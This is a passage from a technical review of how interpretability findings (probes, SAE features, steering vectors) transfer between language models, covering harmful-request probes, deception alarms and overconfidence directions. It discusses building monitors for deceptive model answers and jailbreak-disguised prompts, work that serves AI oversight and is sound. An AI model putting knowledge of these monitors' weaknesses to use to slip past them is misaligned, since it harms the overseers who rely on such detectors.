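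If $r_1 = 0.7$ and $r_2 = 0.6$, the correlation between B's feature and the behaviour could be as low as $r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)} = 0.42 - 0.57 = -0.15$. When both correlations are positive, this lower limit is above zero only if $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ exceeds 1, and here it is 0.85. The average best match between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.681. At that level, A's feature would need a correlation above 0.73 with the behaviour to guarantee that B's feature also correlates positively with it.

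This is a worst case. The same post shows that if the three variables are otherwise random, the expected correlation is $r_1 r_2$, or 0.42 in the example. But two features often differ systematically. Suppose A's feature responds to medical questions and to guessing, while B's responds to medical questions and to careful sourcing. The features correlate because of the medical questions, but the rest of B's feature is negatively correlated with guessing.

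B's behaviour is a separate variable from $y$, which is A's behaviour. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.5 and nothing else is known, the expected correlation between B's feature and B's errors falls to $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.21$. The correlations measured so far can't establish whether B's feature tracks B's behaviour, so the researcher has to test the candidate directly on B.

### Choosing the feature and layer in advance

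The first step is to write down which feature to test, at which layer, with which sign, and how to combine its values across tokens. Otherwise the researcher can try many options on B and report the best one. With 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, the AUC of a feature unrelated to deception varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 40 such features, if they are independent of each other, will score about 0.63 on average.

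*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) avoids this. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 450 training prompts fall into eight groups. For each test, he held out one group and chose the layer using only the other seven. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on the held-out group, so even data from the source model may not clearly identify one layer.

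Tsatsos could use the same layer number in the successor because each successor has the same architecture as its base model. Between families, the researcher has to choose a corresponding layer. Relative depth is a reasonable starting point for average features, but it can be far off for safety features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for SAE features that predict whether a chat model will respond harmfully to a prompt. They did this at every layer of three models and in eight languages. These are the layers, counted from 0, where the signal was strongest for three of the languages:

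| Language of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Gemma-2-9B-IT (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 (59% of depth) | 21 (75%) | 40 (95%) |
| Arabic | 27 (84%) | 24 (86%) | 34 (81%) |
| Chinese | 31 (97%) | 24 (86%) | 28 (67%) |

Someone who found the English feature at layer 19 of Llama and went to the same relative depth in Gemma would test layer 25, which is 15 layers too early. A fixed correction would not help, because the signal peaks later in Gemma than in Llama for English prompts but earlier for Chinese ones.

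Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected the features separately in each model, so the table does not show how one matched feature behaves across the three. They also trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen but used public ones for Gemma, which may explain some of the difference. Still, testing a safety feature at only one layer of a new model family is risky. A researcher can search a range of layers in B using unlabelled text, or choose the layer using some of B's labelled answers and exclude those answers from the final score.

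### Labels from the target's own behaviour

Next, the researcher needs to know when B shows the behaviour. For overconfidence, the researcher asks B questions, records its stated confidence and grades its answers. For deception, the researcher establishes what B had reason to believe and what it told the user. Whoever grades the answers should not see the feature's activations, and the labels should not come from A.

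Tsatsos used training prompts from XSTest, which labels a prompt as unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it. This label is the same for every model, so a probe for it should transfer relatively easily. The AUC of the transferred probes differed from their AUC on the base model by only $-0.011$ to $+0.027$.

The probes kept working even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. A probe responds only to the component of the activations along its weights. If the separation between the classes rotates by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of it, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept more than this, 0.88 to 0.98. If the classes were far apart to begin with, a modest loss of separation barely affects the ranking, so a probe can still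 transfer when the representation has visibly changed.

Transfer can be much worse when the task depends on the target model's factual knowledge. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used anchor prompts to transfer probes between models. On one task built from trivia questions, the transferred probes scored at most 1.5 AUC points (0.015) below native ones. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate target on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every probe transferred to it for that task performed near chance, while its native probe remained strong, so the model contained information that the transferred probes failed to detect.

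A transferred feature can also predict B's errors without revealing anything about B. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether Gemma-2-9B-IT would answer a question correctly. Features from Gemma-2-2B, reading the same question, predicted this nearly as well as the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better. The researchers see this as promising for using small models to oversee large ones, but a likely explanation is that both models' features reflect how hard the question is, or whether the accompanying passage contains the answer. Scores fell by about 20 percent when the researchers removed or swapped the passage.

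Running A's original feature on the same questions and B's answers is therefore a useful control. If A's activations predict B's errors as well as B's matched feature does, the test has not shown that the matched feature tracks anything specific to B.

### Native probes, random features and plain text

An AUC of 0.75 for the matched feature means little by itself, because it could be close to the best possible result or no better than a word counter's.

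A native probe, trained on B's labelled answers, estimates the score achievable on B. If it scores 0.95 and the matched feature 0.55, as in the Llama-3.2-3B pattern, B's activations contain the signal but the matched feature does not capture it. If both score near 0.5, the problem may be the labels, the layer or the assumption that a single direction represents the behaviour. A native probe can also score badly because it was trained on very few examples, so its score should be reported with the number of labels. If 50 labelled answers are enough to train a native probe that beats the matched feature, there was little reason to transfer the feature.

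Random features show how much of the score comes from chance or from the general structure of the activations. As in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, they should fire about as often as the real features and go through the same selection. Controls also help interpret changes in the representation. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety and found that distillation rotated them about as much as the direction for harmful requests. Without these controls, a reader might have concluded that distillation had specifically changed how the model represents harmful requests.

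The third comparison is a classifier given only the text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious prompts with Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. The word counters were usually more than 95 percent accurate, close to the probes' accuracy. If a word counter does that well, a transferred probe may be responding only to certain words.

A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier depends heavily on the test set. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, such as a prompt about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. The probes that Tsatsos tested beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other sources.

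*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for reading activations. Its probes predict when a safety classifier's verdict departs from the policy of the organisation using it. Of the unsafe items the classifier missed, probes on its internal state caught 29 to 81 percent, while a control using only the text's surface features caught 7 to 56 percent. The probes did better by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination of classifier and dataset. The activations may have added so much more here because the labels describe the mistakes of the model under study, whereas those in *False Sense of Security* describe the prompt.

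A classifier based on word counts is also a weak baseline for a behaviour like deception, which depends on meaning. *Caught in the Act* (2025) used GPT-4o as a text-only judge alongside deception probes for six models. Any text-only classifier should receive all the text the probe could draw on, including B's answer if the probe uses it.

### Length, topic and prompt template

A text-only classifier can show that the classes differ in wording, but it may miss other differences, such as length. Suppose deceptive answers are 200 tokens long, honest ones are 100, and a meaningless feature fires at random on 1 percent of tokens. A detector that flags any answer where the feature fires at least once will flag $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87 percent, of the deceptive answers and only 63 percent of the honest ones. The detector seems to pick up deception weakly, but the gap comes entirely from length. The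 same confound arises in real deception experiments.

To control for length, the researcher can compare answers of similar length or average the feature over tokens, although averaging can dilute a signal that appears in a single sentence. To control for topic, the researcher can hold out whole topics. Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt in the same group as its unsafe counterpart, so a probe could not learn the alarming words in training and recognise them in the test.

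Differences in format between datasets are easy to miss. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published work on training detectors for harmful requests, using harmless prompts from one dataset and harmful ones from another. Only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before continuing. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains.

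Tsatsos fed every model raw text with no chat template, so that a base model and its successors would process identical tokens. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a deployed chat model receives its input in a template, and the template's markers can change the activations at exactly the positions a probe reads. Researchers transferring a finding between models should therefore repeat the test in the chat format used in deployment, preferably with more than one system prompt.

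### Steering and its side effects

If the finding includes a claim about what the feature does, the next test is to strengthen and weaken the feature in B while B generates text. The two changes should shift the behaviour in opposite directions, and by more than a random vector of the same length does. The researcher should choose the strength using B, as Chen and colleagues did for response language.

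The researcher also needs to measure things that should not change. Upadhyaya and Sikdar show that a single outcome can be misleading. In one experiment, they gave three models harmful prompts in Vietnamese. At layer 19, they suppressed features associated with harmless responses to Vietnamese prompts and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones.

| Model | Change in harmful responses (percentage points) | Change in share of lines in Vietnamese (percentage points) | Responses rated fully fluent |
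|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −6.3 | −0.4 | 98% |
| Gemma | −1.9 | −5.1 | 90% |
| Qwen | −4.0 | −61.3 | 64% |

The intervention reduced harmful responses more in Qwen than in Gemma, but it also made Qwen largely stop answering in Vietnamese. Some of the drop in Qwen's harmful responses may therefore be due to the damage to its text.

The size of the side effect was partly predictable from how similar the features were. The decoder directions of the Vietnamese and Chinese features had an average best cosine similarity of 0.81 in Qwen, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama, and the models ranked in the same order for language loss. Qwen's safety features were also close to its features for language identity. Before steering, a researcher can check which other features lie near the matched one in B and test the behaviours associated with them too. Adding a few unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and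 summaries, helps catch side effects that feature similarity does not predict.

If steering the feature does nothing, it may still serve as an alarm, but the claim should be limited to detection.

### Resetting the threshold

The alarm's threshold has to come from B's scores. The procedure in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example to follow, although the paper is not about transfer between models. It sets the threshold on harmless validation prompts so that at most 5 percent of them trigger the alarm, and it uses no test results to choose the probe or the threshold. It also keeps near-duplicates and altered versions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split.

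For a matched feature, the researcher would run B on harmless material and set the cutoff at the value that 5 percent of the feature's scores exceed. This fixes the false positive rate without requiring any examples of the behaviour. Measuring how many real cases the feature detects at that cutoff still requires labelled positives from B.

The harmless prompts used to set a detector's cutoff have to resemble the prompts it will be run on. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. Testing a cutoff only on ordinary requests, such as asking for tips on staying healthy, would not reveal these false positives.

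Even a threshold that looks good can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model B writes 10,000 answers and 1 percent are deceptive. The alarm catches 85 percent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones, so it flags 85 deceptive answers and 990 honest ones.

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
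| Flagged | 85 | 990 | 1,075 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 8,910 | 8,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 1,075 flags are correct, or about 8 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, the same alarm would be right in 89 percent of cases where it fired. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is deceptive, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is:

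$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be correct. Having only 8 percent of flags correct could be good enough if each flag triggers a quick second check, but not if each flag blocks the answer.

The argument from correlations is also weaker when deception is rare. The alarm's yes-or-no output correlates with deception at 0.75 on the balanced test set, but at only 0.24 when 1 percent of answers are deceptive, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If this alarm were model A's and the behaviour were identical in both models, a matched alarm in model B would have to correlate with A's alarm at more than 0.97 to guarantee any positive correlation with deception.

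### Single SAE features or probes?

SAE features may not be the right thing to transfer between models. Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to compare SAE features with linear probes at detecting harmful intent, including in prompts disguised with jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. A linear probe on the full activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

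Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAE reconstruction also loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score dropped by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

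The cause of this result is uncertain. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE may have failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these and other causes. They also point out that the comparison slightly favoured the linear probes, because they had used SAE features to clean the probes' training data.

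Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in conditions where they might be expected to help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in the kind of text. They found no consistent advantage over strong baselines. According to their post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a better method to compare them with.

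Gallifant and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for detecting toxic text in several languages. Their SAE classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on the model's activations. F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flags that are correct. But the SAE classifiers added up features over every token, while the probes used only the last token, so some of the advantage may come from using more of the text. The SAE classifiers also used the whole dictionary, so the result does not help someone who wants to transfer one feature.

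A more theoretical reply, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), argues that linear probes are not a safe alternative either. When a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, a probe can separate the classes perfectly on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones, such as concepts 1 and 3 together when the training data only paired 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. The paper recommends improving the methods for recovering sparse features rather than giving up on them. Current SAEs may be far from that goal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features and found that three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, despite explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

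For detection, it is better by default to fit a probe to labelled examples and transfer it between models with an activation map, and to treat a single matched SAE feature as a hypothesis. If only SAE dictionaries are available, a small group of features is likely to work better than one. This is consistent with the successful transfers described earlier, in which Jiralerspong and Bricken combined several shared features for sycophancy and Wu and Che used ten for refusal.

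SAE features still have the advantage that a person can inspect them. Smith and colleagues note that the question-mark problem was a property of the dataset, so an SAE for any model could have exposed it. A team can therefore check its test prompts with a public SAE for a small model before using the prompts on a target model that has no SAE.

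## Carrying an overconfidence feature from one model to another

A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. Researchers have found directions in several open-weight models that raise or lower stated confidence. Whether such a finding holds in another model depends on what the direction tracks.

### What the feature could be tracking

A feature labelled "overconfidence" could track any of the following:

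- Stated confidence: how sure the answer sounds, or the number the model gives when asked.
- The internal estimate: information in the activations about how likely the model is to be right, whether or not the answer expresses it.
- The gap: stated confidence minus the model's actual rate of being right.

Overconfidence is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Suppose models A and B both state 90 percent confidence on a set of questions, but A is right 70 percent of the time and B 88 percent. A perfectly matched feature for stated confidence would have the same value in both models, even though A is overconfident by 20 points and B by only 2. Someone who labeled the feature "overconfidence" in A and applied the same label in B would flag B, which is almost perfectly calibrated. If they also lowered stated confidence by 20 points in both models, they would fix A but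 make B 18 points underconfident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence, then average the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

This gives 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B. Because the measure uses the absolute value, it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence is uninformative. If A stated 70 percent on every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this. A model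 that is right a share $p$ of the time and always states $p$ gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which would be 0.21 for A. A model that states 100 percent when right and zero when wrong gets 0.

### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the mechanism. It tests two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three sets of questions: PopQA (facts about people and things), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and NQOpen (questions from Google searches). The model answers a question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second turn.

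For questions the model had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one and left the rest unchanged. Just before the model stated its confidence, they measured the difference between its average raw score for high numbers (70 to 99) and its average for low ones (0 to 30). Changes in this difference correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.815 in Qwen and 0.734 in Llama on PopQA.

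Next, they kept the questions on which the replacement sharply lowered confidence. A gradient-based method estimated how much each attention head and each MLP block (the part of a layer that processes one token at a time) contributed to the drop. They selected the ten highest-ranking components and computed a direction for each. With $h$ as the component's output at the last token of the prompt, the direction is its average output with the original answer minus its average output with the replacement:

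$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^{\text{original}}) - h(x_i^{\text{replaced}})\right], \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Subtracting $\alpha v$ should lower stated confidence. They also tried mean ablation, which overwrites each component's output with its average on the replaced prompts. They measured both interventions on all the questions, including those the model answered correctly:

| Questions | Model | Calibration error before | After mean ablation | After steering at the best strength | Brier score before and after steering |
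|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.430 → 0.130 |
| PopQA | Llama | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.495 → 0.161 |
| MMLU | Qwen | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.310 → 0.263 |
| MMLU | Llama | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.265 → 0.242 |
| NQOpen | Qwen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.485 → 0.159 |
| NQOpen | Llama | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.453 → 0.199 |

Steering improves calibration in all six settings, although the best strength was chosen by a sweep over the same questions. Some of the improvement may come from making confidence more uniform. On PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers Llama's calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raises its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Stated confidence at 0.6 therefore matches average accuracy better but separates right answers from wrong ones less well. A model that was right 20 percent of the time and always stated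 20 percent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.160.

Simpler methods can also produce calibrated numbers. Platt scaling, for example, uses labelled answers to fit a simple curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability. In the four settings where Zhao and colleagues compared it with their interventions, its calibration error was between 0.008 and 0.036, always lower than either intervention's. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best calibration method.

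The components are fairly stable within each model, with at least eight of the ten found on PopQA also appearing in the top ten for each of the other question sets. They differ more between models. In Qwen, nearly all of the top components are MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, the most important is an attention head in layer 14 of 28, followed by an MLP block in layer 27 and another attention head in layer 13. Both mechanisms sit in the middle-to-late layers, but Zhao and colleagues found them separately and did not carry a direction from one model to the other. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, someone could use an activation map to carry Llama's directions into Qwen and test them there.

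The feature transferred to Qwen would probably be a direction for stated confidence. In a control experiment on Qwen and PopQA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with both correct and incorrect text. For example, when the question asked for someone's occupation and the model had said "architect", the replacements were "politician" (correct), "political leader" (another accepted answer), "priest" (wrong but plausible) and "board game" (unrelated).

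| Replacement | Change in the high-minus-low score | Top-ten components in common with the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another accepted answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's answer with another wrong one lowers its confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. The components therefore respond to whether an answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. They would work the same way in a model whose answers were usually correct.

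### The internal estimate is a separate signal

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for both stated confidence and the internal estimate in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. To measure accuracy, they had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. A linear probe predicted this figure from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

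At layer 21 of the base Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. On held-out questions, probes explained up to 55 percent of the variance in accuracy and up to 85 percent in stated confidence. The activations therefore contain much information about whether the model will be right, even though its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

The weights of the accuracy and confidence probes point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. When Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predict stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent of its explained variance. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent after they removed ten accuracy directions. A good match between models for one signal is therefore little evidence that the other signal matches too.

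The angle depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar compared differences of class means instead of probe weights, the cosine similarity reached +0.26 at layer 21. When a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They attribute the reversal to reasoning interfering with the confidence signal. But written reasoning can't be the cause, because the joint prompt asks for the rating first and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. Whatever the cause, a confidence direction found with one prompt format may relate to accuracy differently under another, even in the same model.

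To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 instructions, ranging from a note telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to no note at all. Within each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty but not the effect of the instructions. Because the instructions made the confidence vary, the vector may partly represent having been told to sound cautious.

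The vector can still improve calibration when combined with the accuracy probe. The probe estimates how likely the model is to be right on each question, and the method sets the steering strength to bring stated confidence to that level. On mathematics problems, this lowered calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The method explicitly compares stated confidence with expected accuracy, using a separate direction for each, and does not use an overconfidence feature.

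### From a base model to its chat version

Miao and Ungar also added steering vectors from the three base models, unchanged, to the corresponding chat models. Steering strengths are fractions of the average length of the activation vector, and the table shows average stated confidence in percent.

| Chat model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | No steering | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
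| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

Subtracting the vector lowers confidence and adding it raises confidence in all three chat models, so the effect probably does not come from the disruption that any large vector would cause, although the comparison has no random vectors to rule this out. The right strength carries over less well than the direction of the effect. At a strength of −0.50, confidence falls by 49 points in Llama but only 13 in Qwen.

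The confidence direction's effect does transfer here, but in the easiest setting. A chat model starts from its base model's weights and has the same width and layers, so Miao and Ungar needed no activation map. They report only stated confidence for this experiment. They suggest that chat models are overconfident because they fail to express an internal estimate that survives further training. Testing this would require transferring the accuracy probe too and checking it against the chat model's own answers.

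### Looking for the gap itself

A probe can also learn the gap directly. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, did this for multiple-choice questions. If the model gives option $j$ a probability $p_j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the probe learns to predict

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

A value of −0.6 means the model assigns 60 percent probability to a wrong option. The value measures the gap for answer probabilities rather than stated confidence. Adding the predicted values back to the probabilities improved accuracy by 10 percent and reduced calibration error by 50 percent, on average, across three chat models with about 7 billion parameters.

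The paper's title calls the method "transferrable", which refers to transfer to new questions rather than new models. Probes trained on two benchmarks also worked on four others, where on average accuracy rose by 14 percent and calibration error fell by 49 percent. But each of the three language models had its own probes, trained on its own activations and errors.

Miao and colleagues then looked for the same information in individual SAE features. They chose 300 features based on how often each fired and how well it correlated with $r_j$, then removed them one at a time. On average, removing one changed calibration error by 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the best 128 together made accuracy and calibration slightly worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where the best single SAE feature explained less than 6 percent of the variance in correctness,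 while linear probes explained over 35 percent. Matching one SAE feature is therefore unlikely to transfer an overconfidence finding between models, even if the match is excellent.

Groups of features do better at prediction. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones, which holds confidence roughly fixed while varying correctness. They ran the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using public SAEs. They found 255 features in Llama and 3,778 in Gemma that were more active on confident errors but not on uncertain right answers. Suppressing these features one at a time had almost no effect on accuracy. Which features qualified also depended heavily on the cutoff between confident and uncertain answers. With a looser cutoff, only 7.5 percent of Llama's and 16.4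 percent of Gemma's still qualified.

Other features were more active both on confident errors and on uncertain right answers. Just three of these predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of about 0.79. Suppressing 55 of them in Llama raised accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 percent and lowered the entropy of the answer probabilities from 0.824 to 0.205. The drop in entropy made overconfidence worse, although Patel and colleagues count both changes as improvements. With entropy in natural units, the average probability of the chosen answer was at most about 76 percent before and at least 85 percent afterwards, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from at most 14 points to at least 22.

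The results for Llama and Gemma are similar at the level of categories, but Patel and colleagues did not match any features between the two models. It remains unknown whether Llama's three predictive features have counterparts in Gemma.

A direction that predicts errors may not correct them when used for steering. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected no wrong answers in any of seven models, at any of six strengths. The method intervened at a single position and layer, so a better intervention might work. For now, an overconfidence feature is more promising for detecting overconfidence than for reducing it.

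### What is known across model families

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have transferred a confidence or overconfidence direction from one model family to another. The closest is the hallucination probe that Sudakov and colleagues transferred between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with modest scores. It predicts wrong answers, so it concerns the internal estimate and doesn't measure whether the models stated too much confidence. The hedging feature that Ognev and colleagues found in their shared dictionary tracks cautious wording, but it was never compared with accuracy.

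Results within single models suggest that stated confidence will transfer between models more easily than information about accuracy. Miao and Ungar's steering vectors, built only from mathematics problems, also shifted stated confidence on general-knowledge questions, although much less in Qwen than in Llama or Mistral. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another, using areas such as factual recall and mathematics. It found no consistent improvement in calibration, which makes information about accuracy a poor candidate for transfer to a different model.

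Similar names don't show that two features match, either. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a "commit" direction with a confidence direction. Steering with the commit direction moved stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, by less than 1 point on average, while the confidence direction moved it by more than 2 points wherever there was room on the scale.

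One way to avoid the problem is to choose a property whose labels are the same for every model. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, chose ambiguity for this reason, noting that uncertainty from missing knowledge varies greatly between models. They built ambiguity directions separately in models from several families, and steering with these directions improved calibration only sporadically. An ambiguity feature might transfer well, but it would not detect when a model is confidently wrong about a clear question.

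### A proposed test from Llama to Qwen

The following study is a proposal that nobody has run yet. The source model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the target is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They come from different families and have different tokenizers and widths. Miao and Ungar steered the base versions three-quarters of the way through each model, at layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen, so those layers are a natural starting point.

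**Build the direction in Llama.** For each of several thousand questions on varied subjects, ask Llama for its confidence $c$ without an answer, then measure its accuracy $a$ from 50 separate attempts. Fit three ridge probes (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) to the same activations, one each for $c$, $a$ and the gap $c - a$. With $X$ as the centred activations and the same penalty $\lambda$ throughout, the weights of the gap probe are

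$$w_{\text{gap}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top(c - a) = w_c - w_a$$

The overconfidence direction is therefore the confidence direction $w_c$ minus the accuracy direction, and both have to transfer. If Llama's stated confidence is nearly the same on every question, $w_c$ is close to zero and the "overconfidence probe" is just an accuracy probe with its sign reversed.

The feature can be mapped to Qwen by fitting activation maps in both directions on unlabelled chat-format text that contains none of the test questions. These maps then carry over the three probes and a steering vector for stated confidence. The layer, sign and prompt format should be fixed in advance.

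This step **measures Qwen's behaviour** by collecting its stated confidence and accuracy in the same way on about 2,000 new questions. The questions should include many that Llama gets right and Qwen gets wrong, and many where the reverse is true, so that a probe cannot succeed just by recognising hard questions.

**Test whether the feature predicts the gap.** Let $f_i$ be the mapped gap probe's score on question $i$ and $d_i$ the question's difficulty, measured as the error rate of several other models. Then fit:

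$$c_i - a_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_i + \beta_2 c_i + \beta_3 d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A positive $\beta_1$ means that, among equally difficult questions on which Qwen states equal confidence, Qwen is right less often when the feature is higher. The equation has to include stated confidence because it is part of the gap. Otherwise, a feature that only tracked stated confidence would appear to predict overconfidence. As a control, the researchers should also add the score of Llama's original probe, run on Llama's own activations.

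The test needs a large sample if Qwen is well calibrated. Of 1,000 answers with 90 percent stated confidence and 88 percent accuracy, only 120 are wrong. The AUC of a useless feature would then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a score of 0.55 would be weak evidence that the feature works.

The steering test is to subtract the mapped confidence vector while Qwen rates its confidence. Qwen answers the questions in a separate run, so steering cannot affect its accuracy. A second test uses the mapped accuracy probe to set a different steering strength for each question. Both tests should be compared with a native vector and with controls of the same length. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which mapped directions for a different behaviour between model families, offers a suitable standard for the controls.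 A random vector, one at right angles to the real one, and one from the wrong layer or source must each produce less than half of the real vector's effect. Comparing the results with Platt scaling, fitted to as many of Qwen's labelled answers as the transfer used, shows whether the transfer was worth the effort.

| Result in Qwen | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The mapped gap probe predicts errors at equal confidence and difficulty, and adds to Llama's own score | Evidence that the overconfidence finding transfers |
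| Steering lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, and the controls do not | Evidence that the remedy transfers |
| The mapped probe predicts stated confidence but not errors | Only the confidence signal transfers |
| The mapped probe predicts errors, but no better than difficulty or Llama's own score | The models find the same questions hard |
| A native probe predicts errors and the mapped one does not | Qwen has the signal, but the transfer misses it |
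| Steering lowers confidence equally on right and wrong answers | Stated confidence can be controlled, but overconfidence has not been isolated |
| Neither the native nor the mapped probe predicts errors | Inconclusive, since the prompt, layer or labels may be at fault |

On current evidence, the mapped vector will probably change Qwen's stated confidence, but the mapped gap probe will add little predictive information beyond question difficulty. If so, a team could reuse the vector to adjust Qwen's stated confidence, but would still need graded answers from Qwen to decide what level is appropriate.

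## Carrying a deception feature from one model to another

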